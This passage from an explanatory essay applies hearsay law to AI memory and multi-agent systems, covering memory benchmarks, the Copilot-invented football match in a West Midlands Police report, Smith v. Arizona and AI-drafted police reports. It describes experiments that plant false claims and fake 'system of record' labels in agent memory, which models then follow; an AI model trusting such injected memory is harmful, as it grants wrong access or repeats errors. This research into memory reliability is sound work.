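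This is a good result for one change to a prompt, though the model still dropped some hedges. The new prompt would probably help less with the promotion that had ended, because the user's remark was true and fairly confident when the user made it, so there was little doubt to preserve. The paper does not report trying the new prompt on those sessions.

For the last remedy, Kwon added a lookup in an authoritative identity directory, which listed Alice as a viewer while the memory called her an admin. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B each decided 30 requests in this condition and got them all right without escalating any. They also granted legitimate requests when the memory and the directory agreed. The instruction to distrust the memory was unnecessary, since the agent followed the directory even when the memory was worded as a plain fact.

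The directory was correct by design and the prompt called it authoritative, so the models never had to choose between two fallible sources. In a real system, a directory this good would make the remembered clearance unnecessary. The result is still useful for access control and similar decisions, where such a record often exists, but only if the agent actually consults the directory. A stored sentence that merely claims to come from the system of record is no more reliable than a flat assertion, and the comparison of wordings showed that it is just as persuasive.

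### Keeping the evidence instead of the conclusion

For many claims there is no directory, and the only check is to redo the work. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, a companion paper, tested what a memory must contain to make that possible. In one problem, seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2 come to $46. Kwon planted a false subtotal of $27 for the pens, so the model arrived at $55. A new session then received only a short note about the first session and a message that the pens subtotal was wrong and needed rechecking.

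When the note contained the prices and quantities, Llama-3.1-8B found the right total 99 per cent of the time and Grok 4.3 always did. Neither model ever found it when the note contained only the $55, because nobody can correct a sum without the numbers that went into it.

When the note contained neither the prices nor the total, Llama and Grok both declined to answer in all 96 attempts. When it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer 17 per cent of the time and Grok 57 per cent. For these models, a conclusion without its evidence was worse than no memory. Of eight models tested, the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions. But software often requires a model to fill in a field, and when Kwon required a numerical answer, these four repeated the old wrong total in 72 to 100 per cent of cases. With an empty note, the number they gave was never the old total.

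In the payment example, "The server change broke the payment test" corresponds to the $55, and the log and the chat message correspond to the prices and quantities. Kwon recommends keeping the evidence and dropping the conclusion when space is short, since a later session can work out the conclusion again. This is good advice where the evidence is short and easy to identify. When a shopping list was too long for the note, the models added up the items that remained and gave a wrong total, usually without warning.

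Memory products don't necessarily keep the right things. Mem0 saved the prices in this experiment, but its memories also contained an average of 38 numbers that were not in the session, some invented and others correctly calculated. Even Claude Opus 4.8 found the right total from these memories only 11 per cent of the time.

### How often memory systems get it wrong

Kwon's experiments each follow a few claims closely. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured errors over much longer conversations. In the medium-length version of the benchmark, its 20 simulated users exchange about 30,000 rounds of dialogue with an assistant. The researchers know which facts a memory system should extract from each session and which older facts it should update, so they can identify the step where an error occurs. They used GPT-4o for scoring.

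No system had an extraction accuracy above 62 per cent. Most update failures were omissions. Mem0 made 25.5 per cent of the required updates correctly and missed 74 per cent, and Zep missed 52 per cent. Every system made incorrect updates in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. A missed update also kept Alice an admin, but many updates in the benchmark failed because the system had never stored the older fact.

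The benchmark also measures whether a system ignores assistant statements that the user never confirmed, which the researchers call false memory resistance. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user thanks it but mentions Linda and Joseph, and the system still stores Mark. Mem0 kept out 56.8 per cent of such statements. A higher score is better, though a system can also score high by storing very little.

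Later systems have improved on some of these scores. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model trained to decide whether to save a piece of information, wait for more, search older memories or ignore it. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which compares each new entry with related ones before saving it. The table gives results on the medium-length version in per cent, and lower is better in the last column.

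| System | Extraction accuracy | Correct updates | Distractors kept out | Wrong or invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 60.9 | 25.5 | 56.8 | 19.2 |
| MemOS | 59.6 | 62.1 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| MemReader, 4B model | 92.0 | 94.6 | 19.2 | 28.7 |
| MOSAIC | 72.0 | 55.8 | 69.7 | 10.2 |

MemReader nearly solved extraction and updating, but it let in four out of five distractors, and answers based on its memories contained more errors than those based on mem0's. Its developers may not have seen the distractor score as a problem, because their table marks it as "lower is better", the reverse of the benchmark's definition. The most recent result, reported in *ConMem* (October 2026), shows the same weakness. The system kept 93.5 per cent of valid memories in a sample of 400 cases but rejected only 38.5 per cent of distractors.

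These comparisons are rough because the MemReader team used a different model for scoring and took the older systems' results from the original paper. MemTensor researchers also worked on both the benchmark and MemReader, and the company develops MemOS, the strongest system in the first round of tests. Even so, several teams have now found that a system can become very good at recording what people say while remaining poor at leaving out what nobody confirmed.

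Memory systems also often miss contradictions between entries. Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure. Mem0 detected 4 per cent of them, LangMem and Zep 2 per cent each, and MOSAIC 66 per cent. MOSAIC ran on a newer language model than the others, which may explain part of its lead.

### What a hearsay rule would have asked

If someone offered mem0's sentence in court to prove that Alice was an admin, they would be relying on the truth of a remark that a user made outside the hearing. That remark would be hearsay. Kwon uses "hearsay" more narrowly, for expressions such as "reportedly" and "rumor has it", but in the legal sense even an unhedged statement such as "Alice's clearance is admin" is hearsay when it comes from an absent speaker.

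The court would ask who made the remark and whether that person had first-hand knowledge of the promotion. A manager who had changed Alice's clearance would know about it directly, while a colleague might only have heard about it from someone else. Mem0's entry doesn't identify the speaker, so nobody could check. Unless an exception applied, the court would exclude the sentence, and whoever relied on it would need a witness or better evidence.

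For the promotion that had ended, a live witness would have helped in a slightly different way from the one Raleigh wanted. The user had perceived, remembered and described the promotion correctly, and had no reason to lie. But a lawyer could have asked the user whether Alice was still an admin, whereas stored text records only what was true when it was written.

Adding "a user states" would have satisfied none of these demands. It names a category of speaker but not how the speaker knew. More importantly, it had no consequences. When a lawyer learns who made a statement, she can summon that person or ask the judge to exclude it. Kwon's agent could have escalated, but its instructions didn't tell it to escalate second-hand claims, and most of the models did not do so on their own. A source label needs a rule for what to do with it, applied either when the agent reads the entry or earlier,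 at an admission gate that decides what may enter the store. Someone also has to check that the label is true, because a false "system of record" label worked as well as anything else.

A hearsay rule would still have let the agent remember the claim that Alice had been promoted. As with the customers' letters to General Motors, whether the rule applies depends on how the statement is used. An agent that reads "Alice was promoted to admin" and looks her up in the directory is using the sentence as a reason to check, which makes sense whether or not the sentence is true.

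## A football match that never took place, in a police intelligence report

On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in a European competition. Three weeks earlier, a safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on the safety of events, had decided to bar Maccabi's supporters, as West Midlands Police had recommended. The force later explained its reasons in a written report, which mentioned a 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham United that never took place. An employee had got the false information from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web.

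Two inquiries traced the error. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the Home Secretary in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The Home Affairs Committee, whose MPs questioned the police twice, published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). The advisory group was not a court and could consider any hearsay, so nobody broke a rule of evidence. But the case shows how a claim gains authority as people pass it on.

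### From a search to a safety group

An officer who wanted to know when Maccabi had last played in the UK first searched the national system where football officers file reports on past matches, and found nothing. The national lead for football policing later told the Home Affairs Committee that the club had played in the country, but that nobody had recorded any incidents. One MP asked why the search had not stopped there. The empty result suggested there had been no trouble, but it didn't show when the last match was.

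The chief constable described the next steps in a letter to the committee (Guildford, 2026). A football officer searched Google, and on 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager also used Copilot. The eventual report placed the match in the group stage of the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. Such details make a claim look as if someone has looked it up. West Ham did play at home that evening, but against the Greek club Olympiacos in a different competition, so any fixture list would have shown the mistake.

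The intelligence manager, who knew that the match came from Copilot, emailed the result to the silver commander the same day. (In British police operations, the gold commander sets the strategy and the silver commander plans the tactics.) The silver commander wrote the match into his plan, and on 17 September the intelligence manager presented it to the first gold meeting. Guildford's letter doesn't mention a check at any of these steps or say whether the email or the briefing named Copilot, so the commanders may have known only that the claim came from their own intelligence manager.

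The silver commander prepared the written report, dated 23 October, and Cooke found that the most senior level of the force had approved it. Some of its contents had never gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing it, so the officers who assess sources had no chance to ask where the West Ham claim came from. The report presented the claim as fact, without a hedge or any mention of a search. The group's chair had asked for information "capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the claim the group received had senior officers' approval and no source.

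The false match had little to do with the original ban, because the group had already made its decision on 16 October. Cooke's team reviewed recordings of the police briefings on 7 and 16 October and found that neither contained the errors that first appeared in the written report. A member of the committee nevertheless told the Commons, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), that the fictitious game was one of the reasons for the ban. The police watchdog, the IOPC, wrote in August 2026 that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the decision, but that briefing came too late to have influenced the first decision.

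The match could still have had some influence. It was in the silver commander's plan when the force decided what to recommend, and the group had the written report on 24 October, when it reconsidered the ban and kept it. But the sentence contained only the claim that the two clubs had played, with no mention of trouble at the match. An assistant chief constable also pointed out to MPs that the search was done when the force still expected to admit Maccabi's supporters, so it is unlikely that anyone was looking for a reason to ban them.

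### What the police wrote about Amsterdam

The force changed its mind because of what it believed had happened in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. There had been serious disorder, some of it caused by Maccabi supporters. Cooke compared the force's written claims with the accounts of the Dutch police and with official Dutch reports:

| What West Midlands Police wrote | What Cooke found |
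|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were deployed over several days | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
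| Several police officers were injured | One officer had suffered hearing loss |

Most of these claims exaggerate something that did happen. The one about the river turns the victim into the attacker.

The figure of 5,000 officers was an inference that was reported as fact. Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that it was the silver commander's "professional assumption" about how many officers such an operation would need over three or four days. The report presented it as the number the Dutch had used, and nobody rang Amsterdam to confirm it. The Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with an Israel match in Paris, which is another possible origin of the figure.

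Much of the force's account rested on an unrecorded video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October. A chief inspector took notes by hand, briefed the silver commander that day and the gold commander the next morning, typed the notes into an email on 9 October, and did not keep the originals. The national football lead described this call to MPs as "first-hand evidence". In the terms of Rule 602, the chief inspector had first-hand knowledge of what the Dutch commanders said, but not of what had happened in Amsterdam. The Dutch later disputed parts of the force's account of the call, and there was no good record to settle the matter.

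The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It says some of the questionable information in a letter the gold commander sent to the group on 10 October, before the ban, came from an AI search. If the committee is right, these claims mattered more than the West Ham match did. It is unclear which claims came from AI. The committee gives three examples from the letter: that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 police, that "people were thrown into the river", and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities. Guildford attributed all three to the Dutch call, and the force's own records do the same for the figure of 2,000.

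The police also had sounder reasons for concern, including high-confidence intelligence of tension in Birmingham and a call for local people to "arm themselves". The committee accepted that the risk was real. But it was largely a risk to Maccabi's supporters, while the force's presentations concentrated on the risk from them. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected what the police told the group and how strongly they put it. The committee agreed, and criticised the group for not challenging evidence about events that were on the public record.

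### The chief constable's denials

MPs first asked Guildford about West Ham on 1 December 2025. He said the claim was "completely wrong" and that he had been told it came from "social media scraping". He denied that anyone had used an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said instead that an officer had found nothing in the football system and had googled the answer. "We do not use AI," he said. When the chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function, Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. The assistant chief constable beside him also said that AI was not used.

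Guildford learned about Copilot three days later, and on 12 January he wrote to correct his evidence. His letter, quoted in The Spectator, said he had "understood and been advised" that the match came from Google. Meanwhile, Cooke had interviewed another member of the force, who attributed the error to Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

The denial had reached Parliament much as the match had reached the advisory group. Guildford had not watched anyone search for the match and was repeating what colleagues had told him, so a court applying Rule 602 would not have let him testify to how they found it. The chair's question about Google was good cross-examination, but Guildford couldn't know the answer, which the intelligence manager could have given in a sentence. Like Guildford, Dyer had no personal knowledge to draw on if asked about the plot against James I.

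The committee said that people within the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by 6 January, but that nobody had told the chief constable. It concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He has since retired. The IOPC is investigating him and four others, and has not yet decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

The inspectorate's final report recommended that chief constables introduce quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also called for guidance under which members of advisory groups would declare their use of AI and have a human verify the output. A declaration in the email of 5 September would have warned the silver commander about the West Ham match, but it would not have caught his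 own assumptions, such as the 5,000 officers. A human had also already relayed the claim about the match without verifying it.

### An expert with somebody else's notes

The force gave the advisory group a professional judgement and the second-hand statements it was based on. Expert witnesses often do the same. In *Smith v. Arizona*, which the US Supreme Court decided in June 2024, the expert relied on the notes of a colleague who never testified.

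The police found Jason Smith with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at a state crime laboratory, tested the material, kept notes and signed a report. She no longer worked there by the time of the trial, so the prosecution called Greggory Longoni, another analyst, who had not taken part in the tests. Longoni used Rast's notes to tell the jury which tests she had carried out on which items. He then gave what he called his independent opinion that the items were methamphetamine, marijuana and cannabis. The jury convicted Smith.

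The Arizona courts saw no hearsay problem because, in their view, Longoni had repeated Rast's statements only to show the basis of his opinion, and Smith could cross-examine Longoni about that opinion. This argument draws on the reasoning behind Rule 703, which lets experts rely on inadmissible material. The federal rule's drafters had doctors in mind. A doctor makes life-and-death decisions using what patients, relatives, nurses and technicians report, and it would be odd for a court to reject a diagnosis because the radiographer had not testified. If jurors hear inadmissible material that an expert relied on, the judge will, on request, instruct them to use it only to evaluate the expert's opinion.

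Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, reasoned that Rast's statements supported Longoni's opinion only if they were true. If Rast had mixed up the samples or never run the tests, Longoni's training could not have told him what was in the bags. So the prosecution had offered her statements for their truth, whatever purpose it gave for them. The Court contrasted this with *Tennessee v. Street* (1985), in which a defendant claimed that a sheriff had made him copy an accomplice's confession. The prosecution read out the accomplice's confession so that the jury could compare it with the defendant's. The jury could see how the two differed whether or not the accomplice had told the truth.

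Labelling the notes "basis" cannot stop Longoni's opinion from depending on their accuracy. Suppose he is right 95 per cent of the time when the notes are accurate and 50 per cent of the time when they are not. If the notes are accurate 80 per cent of the time, his opinion is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86 per cent of the time. If they are accurate only half the time, his opinion is right 72.5 per cent of the time. To decide how far to trust Longoni, jurors therefore have to judge how careful Rast was, and they cannot learn that by questioning Longoni.

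Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, agreed that the conviction could not stand as it was but thought the Court had done needless damage to evidence law. Before Rule 703, lawyers often had to prove an expert's premises separately and then put them to the expert in long hypothetical questions. Judges and scholars had criticised this practice for decades. Alito preferred to rely on the judge's instruction to the jury. His practical objection is serious, but when an opinion has no support apart from the absent person's statement, jurors following the instruction must evaluate the opinion without deciding whether its only support is true.

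The ruling rests on the right to confront witnesses, so it does not change Rule 703 for civil cases. The Court also left the Arizona courts to decide whether Rast's notes were "testimonial", which *Crawford* requires for that right to apply. An expert in Longoni's place may still explain how the laboratory normally works, or say what would follow if certain test results were accurate, as long as the prosecution proves those results separately.

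### The coordinating agent as expert

A coordinating agent that summarises its sub-agents' reports is often in Longoni's position. Suppose the online shop's coordinator sends one sub-agent to read the test log and another to investigate the payment server. The first reports that the test failed with a connection error, and the second reports that the server's address changed at two in the morning. The coordinator concludes that the address change broke the test. Its reasoning may be excellent, but it has seen neither the log nor the server's records, because only the sub-agents received the tool results. If the first sub-agent opened last week's log by mistake, the conclusion is unsupported.

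Adding "based on the sub-agents' reports" to the coordinator's conclusion doesn't help much. Readers can see where the premises came from, but the conclusion still depends on those premises being true. If a user questions the coordinator, it will explain how it reasoned from the two reports, and that explanation can be entirely correct while the wrong log goes unnoticed. To find the mistake, someone has to open the log or send another agent to read it.

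The doctor's reliance on a laboratory in the drafters' example seems reasonable because a doctor knows from long experience how often the laboratory's results are wrong, sees the patient as well, and can repeat a test that doesn't fit. A coordinator could have similar grounds for trust if its developers had measured how often its sub-agents misread logs and had given it access to the raw files. If it has neither the error rate nor the files, it relies on the sub-agents without doing the validation that the drafters expected of an expert.

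Some uses of a sub-agent's report don't depend on its truth. If two sub-agents give different times for the server change, the coordinator can send a third to check the records without believing either of them. This resembles the comparison of confessions in *Street*. A coordinator can also state its conclusion conditionally, as a hypothetical question does, by saying that if the log shows a connection error and the address changed overnight, the change probably broke the test. This is honest, but a later consolidation step may drop the "if", just as Zep dropped "rumor has it" in Kwon's test.

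Anthropic described a working system of this kind in June 2025, in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and starts several sub-agents, which search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines these into a draft answer, and a separate citation agent then searches the documents for the passage that supports each claim. On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 working alone. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models process, as an ordinary chat.

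The gain is a good reason not to ban second-hand claims between agents. If the lead agent had to read every page itself, dividing the work would lose most of its benefit. But Anthropic found that passing everything through the lead agent could lose information, which it compared to the "game of telephone". For some tasks, it let sub-agents save their full work to files and send back only short references, so that the lead agent or anyone else could open the original. In Birmingham, a link from the silver commander's plan to the Copilot answer would have let every later reader see where the claim about the match came from.

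An accurate citation shows that the agent didn't invent a claim, but the cited page may be wrong. Human testers noticed that early versions of the system favored content farms (websites that mass-produce pages to rank well in searches) over more authoritative sources that ranked lower. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, and its automated grading scored the quality of sources separately from whether they matched the claims.

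### What happens to a claim in a chain of models

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested longer chains of rewriting in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had language models translate English texts into another language and back over many rounds, without returning to the original. Factual errors accumulated, at a rate that depended on the languages and on how complicated the chain was. Tighter instructions and a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random, slowed the accumulation but did not stop it.

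*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2025) tracked changes in tone and style, including length, positivity and toxicity, as text passed along a chain of models. Each model rephrased the previous model's text, continued it or took inspiration from it. These properties tended to drift towards levels typical of the model, whatever the starting text, and open-ended tasks produced stronger drift than rephrasing. An instruction to "summarise the findings and add insights" may therefore carry more risk than one to copy out the relevant lines, though neither experiment tested agents that could consult the original source.

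The cost of a relay can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. When it says yes, the strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing "yes" if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false:

$$LR_0 = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

Now someone passes the answer on and reverses it 10 per cent of the time, at random. The listener hears "yes" either because the source said yes and the relay kept it, or because the source said no and the relay reversed it:

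$$LR_1 = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.74}{0.26} \approx 2.8$$

A second relay with the same fault brings the ratio to 0.692/0.308, or about 2.2. In general, if each relay reverses a share *e* of messages, the probability that the answer is still correct after *n* relays is

$$p_n = \tfrac{1}{2} + (p_0 - \tfrac{1}{2})(1 - 2e)^n$$

and the likelihood ratio is $p_n/(1-p_n)$. The last column of the table shows what a listener should believe after hearing "yes" about a claim that initially had a 20 per cent chance of being true.

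| Relays | Answer still correct | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 2.8 | 42% |
| 2 | 69% | 2.2 | 36% |
| 5 | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 10 | 53% | 1.1 | 22% |

After ten relays, the answer provides almost no evidence, even though each person or model in the chain was 90 per cent reliable. Even if the source is never wrong, the likelihood ratio after one such relay cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

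Real relays can fail in ways other than random reversal. A relay that loses messages at random, without changing any, leaves the ratio at 4 for those that arrive. A relay that passes on every "yes" but turns 10 per cent of "no" answers into "yes" lowers the ratio to about 2.9, though listeners who know about this bias can give more credence to a "no". The police letter and report mostly exaggerated, so they were closer to this kind of relay than to random reversal. The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but two models with the same training may misread the same phrase in the same way.

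The calculation applies only to relays that add no evidence. The silver commander's approval could not make the West Ham match more likely to have happened unless he had checked it, and several officers repeating one search result are still one source. An independent check has a much larger effect. If an officer who received the claim after one relay had consulted a fixture list that is right 95 per cent of the time, finding the match there would have multiplied the ratio of 2.8 by 19, to about 54, and not finding it would have divided the ratio by 19, to about 0.15.

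## Police reports, from a 1930 New York case to drafts written by AI

Courts often accept a relayed claim without hearing from the person who made it. They do this most readily with routine records, because a large organisation could prove very little if everyone who contributed to its files had to testify. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), the New York Court of Appeals had to decide whether a police report about a road accident was such a record.

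John Johnson died when his motorcycle collided with a truck at an intersection, and his estate sued. Witnesses disagreed sharply about what happened. The defendants offered a report that a policeman had filed at his station house. The policeman had not seen the collision and had written down what people at the scene told him. The trial judge excluded the report, and the defendants appealed on that ground alone.

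They had a good argument from the wording of the law. A New York statute of 1928 admitted any record made in the regular course of business, and it defined business to include every occupation. The statute also said that the maker's "lack of personal knowledge" could affect a record's weight but not its admissibility. Policemen regularly file reports as part of their job, so on a literal reading this report was admissible even though the policeman who wrote it hadn't seen the crash.

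The court looked instead at the statute's purpose. Since 1815, New York shopkeepers had been able to prove a customer's debt from their account books, but only under certain conditions, such as employing no clerk. The legislature wanted to let a modern firm use its books without calling every clerk who had made a sale. Those clerks had a duty to report their sales accurately. The court upheld the exclusion because the people at the intersection had no duty to tell the policeman anything, and it could not tell whether they had seen the collision or were repeating what others had said.

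The court also said that the policeman had not made his memorandum in the regular course of any business. Later lawyers have mostly read the case more narrowly. According to the drafters' note to the federal rules, the policeman does act in the regular course of his work but the bystander doesn't, so "an essential link is broken" even if the policeman records the bystander's words accurately. Most courts have agreed, though the note lists Wigmore, the author of a leading treatise on evidence, as disagreeing.

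### A ground for every link

Federal Rule 805 turns this reasoning into a general test. Hearsay within hearsay is admissible if each statement falls under an exception. Suppose a police report reads, "A bystander said the truck went through a red light", and a party offers it to prove that the light was red. The officer states that the bystander said this, and the bystander states that the truck ran the light. The officer's duty to keep records may bring the first statement under an exception, but not the second.

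The bystander's words can still be admitted on another ground. New York courts continue to apply the rule this way, and in *Memenza v Cole* the court gave an admission as an example of such a ground. If the truck's driver told the policeman that he had run the light, the estate could use his words against him. If a bystander shouted in shock, as the truck hit, that the driver had run the light, the exception for excited utterances might apply. The theory is that excitement keeps people from making things up, although the drafters acknowledged the criticism that it also makes them worse observers. They also noted that courts hesitate to accept an unidentified bystander's words as the only proof that he saw anything.

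Under Rule 805, a court examines each link separately, with no limit on the number of links. This is a weakness, because errors accumulate. Ten relays that are each 90 per cent reliable leave almost no evidence, as the calculation for the Birmingham case showed, yet a court might accept each relay as it would a careful clerk's work. A judge who noticed the accumulated error would have to exclude the record on the separate ground that it looked untrustworthy.

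### The conditions for a business record

The federal exception for business records is Rule 803(6), which applies to non-profit organisations as well as companies. Before reforms like it, courts could require every person who had helped to make a record to identify it. Judge Learned Hand remarked that under such rules "nobody need ever pay a debt" if the creditor's business was large enough. The US attorney general complained in the 1930s that a prosecution had run into difficulty because a bank employed 18 bookkeepers, who made their entries by machine, and the court wanted the one who had made the relevant entry.

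The House Judiciary Committee's text of Rule 803(6) sets conditions for admitting a record instead of requiring those witnesses. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The knowledge requirement guards against errors of perception, and the timing requirement reduces errors of memory. According to the drafters' note, the person who supplied the information must also have been acting in the course of the organisation's regular activity, which is the requirement the court applied in *Johnson*.

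The organisation must have kept the record in the course of that activity, and must have made such records regularly. The drafters listed several reasons to trust routine records: systematic checking, habits of precision, businesses' reliance on their own records, and the employee's continuing duty to be accurate. If a payroll clerk gets the wages wrong, workers will complain on pay day, but a one-off memo might never be checked.

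A custodian or other qualified witness has to show that the record meets these conditions, either by testifying or by signing a certificate. That person need not have made the record. The other side can still keep it out by showing that its source, or the way it was prepared, indicates a lack of trustworthiness. This gives the judge some discretion, though less than judges have under the case-by-case reliability tests some courts use.

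An admissible record may contain opinions and diagnoses as well as events. The drafters included opinions and diagnoses because courts had disagreed about medical records, where a doctor's conclusion may be the most important entry. An inference in a routine record can therefore be admitted as evidence, but only as a record of what someone concluded at the time.

### A railway engineer's account of a collision

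A company can also routinely collect evidence for its own defence. On the night of 25 December 1940, a train struck a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts, killing Howard Hoffman's wife.

He sued the trustees who ran the railway, claiming that the crew had not rung the bell, blown the whistle or kept a light burning at the front of the train. Two days after the accident, the train's engineer gave a signed statement at a railway freight office to a company official and a representative of the state utilities commission. The engineer died before the trial, and the trustees offered his statement as a business record.

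In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a statement that a railway had taken after an accident. The railway's trustees had offered to prove that it took such statements regularly, but Justice Douglas answered that regularity was not enough. If it were, any company could set up a system for recording its own version of accidents and use those records in court without exposing anyone to cross-examination. Payrolls and bills of lading help a railway to run, so mistakes in them cause it trouble, whereas Douglas wrote that the main use of an accident report was "in litigating, not in railroading".

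The lower court had been blunter, calling the engineer's statement "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark dissented, pointing out that by this reasoning a court could exclude almost any grocer's account book, because a grocer also gains from recording a larger debt. The drafters of the federal rules took this objection seriously and found no formula that would always give the right answer. Their rule admits routine records by default and screens suspicious ones with the trustworthiness condition. They also noted that courts had excluded a doctor's report on an injured person when the side that commissioned it offered it as evidence, but had admitted such a report when the opposing side did.

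### Notes of something the witness has forgotten

Rule 803(5) applies when a witness in court once knew about an event but no longer remembers it well enough to testify fully. A party may have the witness's notes read aloud if she made or adopted them while the event was fresh in her mind and they accurately reflect what she knew. The jury hears the notes but doesn't receive them as an exhibit unless the other side offers them.

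The drafters conceded that a witness's forgetting does not make a note more accurate. They required the witness to have forgotten because lawyers and insurance investigators would otherwise prepare careful written statements to use in place of live testimony.

Suppose a trial had depended on what was said in the video call between West Midlands Police and the Dutch commanders, and the chief inspector who took notes no longer remembered the call. His notes from the call would have been a good candidate for this exception, but he did not keep them. The email he typed eight days later would be more open to challenge. Under Rule 805, the Dutch account of events in Amsterdam would still need its own ground for admission.

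### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Police officers in several US states now use AI to write the first version of a report. The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells body cameras. A rival called Code Four uses the video as well as the sound, according to the Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). Axon told Ars Technica, in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that Draft One works strictly from a transcript of the audio. A claim in such a report passes through several layers:

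| Layer | What can go wrong | How someone could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recording | A television or passing traffic mixes with the voices | Ask the people who were there |
| Transcript | The software mishears a word or credits it to the wrong speaker | Listen to the recording |
| Model's narrative | The model adds an inference or misreads the scene | Compare it with the transcript and recording |
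| Officer's signature | The officer approves a passage without reading it, or without remembering the event | Question the officer and review the footage |

The chain starts with the people whose voices are on the recording. If a bystander tells an officer that the truck ran a red light, the court faces the same problem as in *Johnson*, with a transcript and a model added. The recording is an improvement because the court can hear exactly what the bystander said. But it doesn't show whether he saw the light, and he still had no duty to report accurately.

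The transcript and the narrative have no human author, and courts have separate rules for purely machine-made output. No person vouches for the story as a whole until the officer signs it. Unlike the policeman in *Johnson*, this officer was present for what the camera recorded, and Rule 803(5) covers a record that a witness either made or "adopted". But the record must reflect what the witness knew. If the microphone recorded a threat that the officer never heard, the sentence about the threat isn't the officer's recollection, even if it's true.

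In Draft One's standard acknowledgement, the officer confirms that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". A department can reword the acknowledgement or turn it off. David Ferguson, who heads an association of Utah defence lawyers, told the Park Record that reading the draft could change the officer's recollection, because people absorb each other's observations when they compare notes. An officer could then testify sincerely to something that came only from the software. Rule 612 lets the other side inspect a document that a witness uses to refresh her memory on the stand. That helps only if the document shows which parts came from the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reviewed police reports, department policies and Axon's manuals and found that documents written with Draft One often don't show this.

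In a criminal trial, the jury may never see the police report. Rule 803(8), the hearsay exception for public records, does not cover police officers' observations in criminal cases, so the prosecution will normally need the officer's testimony. But the report can do harm before trial. It is often the only official record of an incident, as the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, and it affects decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. A defendant who pleads guilty does not get to cross-examine the officer at trial.

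### The officer who turned into a frog

The best-known error in an AI-drafted police report comes from Utah, and the accounts of it conflict. In late October 2025, Parker Sever, the police chief of Heber City, told the city council about the draft. He said it looked just like an officer's work until it described the officer becoming a frog and a magic book granting wishes. A "Harry Potter" film had been playing in the background. According to the Park Record, Sever heard the story from his son-in-law, who works for the police in West Jordan, another Utah city that used such software.

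In December, FOX 13 News reported in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the officer was from Heber City, the incident had happened earlier that month, and the film was "The Princess and the Frog". FOX 13's source was a Heber City sergeant named Keel. The story doesn't identify the program that wrote the draft. Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* identifies it as Draft One but gives no source for this.

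FOX 13 also describes a later demonstration of Code Four using a mock traffic stop. Code Four produced a fairly normal report that needed some corrections. Axios repeats FOX 13's account of the frog in *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

Sever told his version before Heber City began its own trial of the software in early November. Either there were two frog incidents, or the city, month and film changed as people repeated one story. The original draft might settle this, but Draft One doesn't keep its drafts. In each account, film dialogue ended up in a report as something that had happened to an officer. The transcript may have been accurate, with the model mistaking a character's words for part of the incident.

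The frog error is a poor guide to how well officers catch believable errors. Any officer would notice a frog in a report before signing it, but a line from a crime drama, such as "he's got a knife", would be much harder to spot because it fits in a police report.

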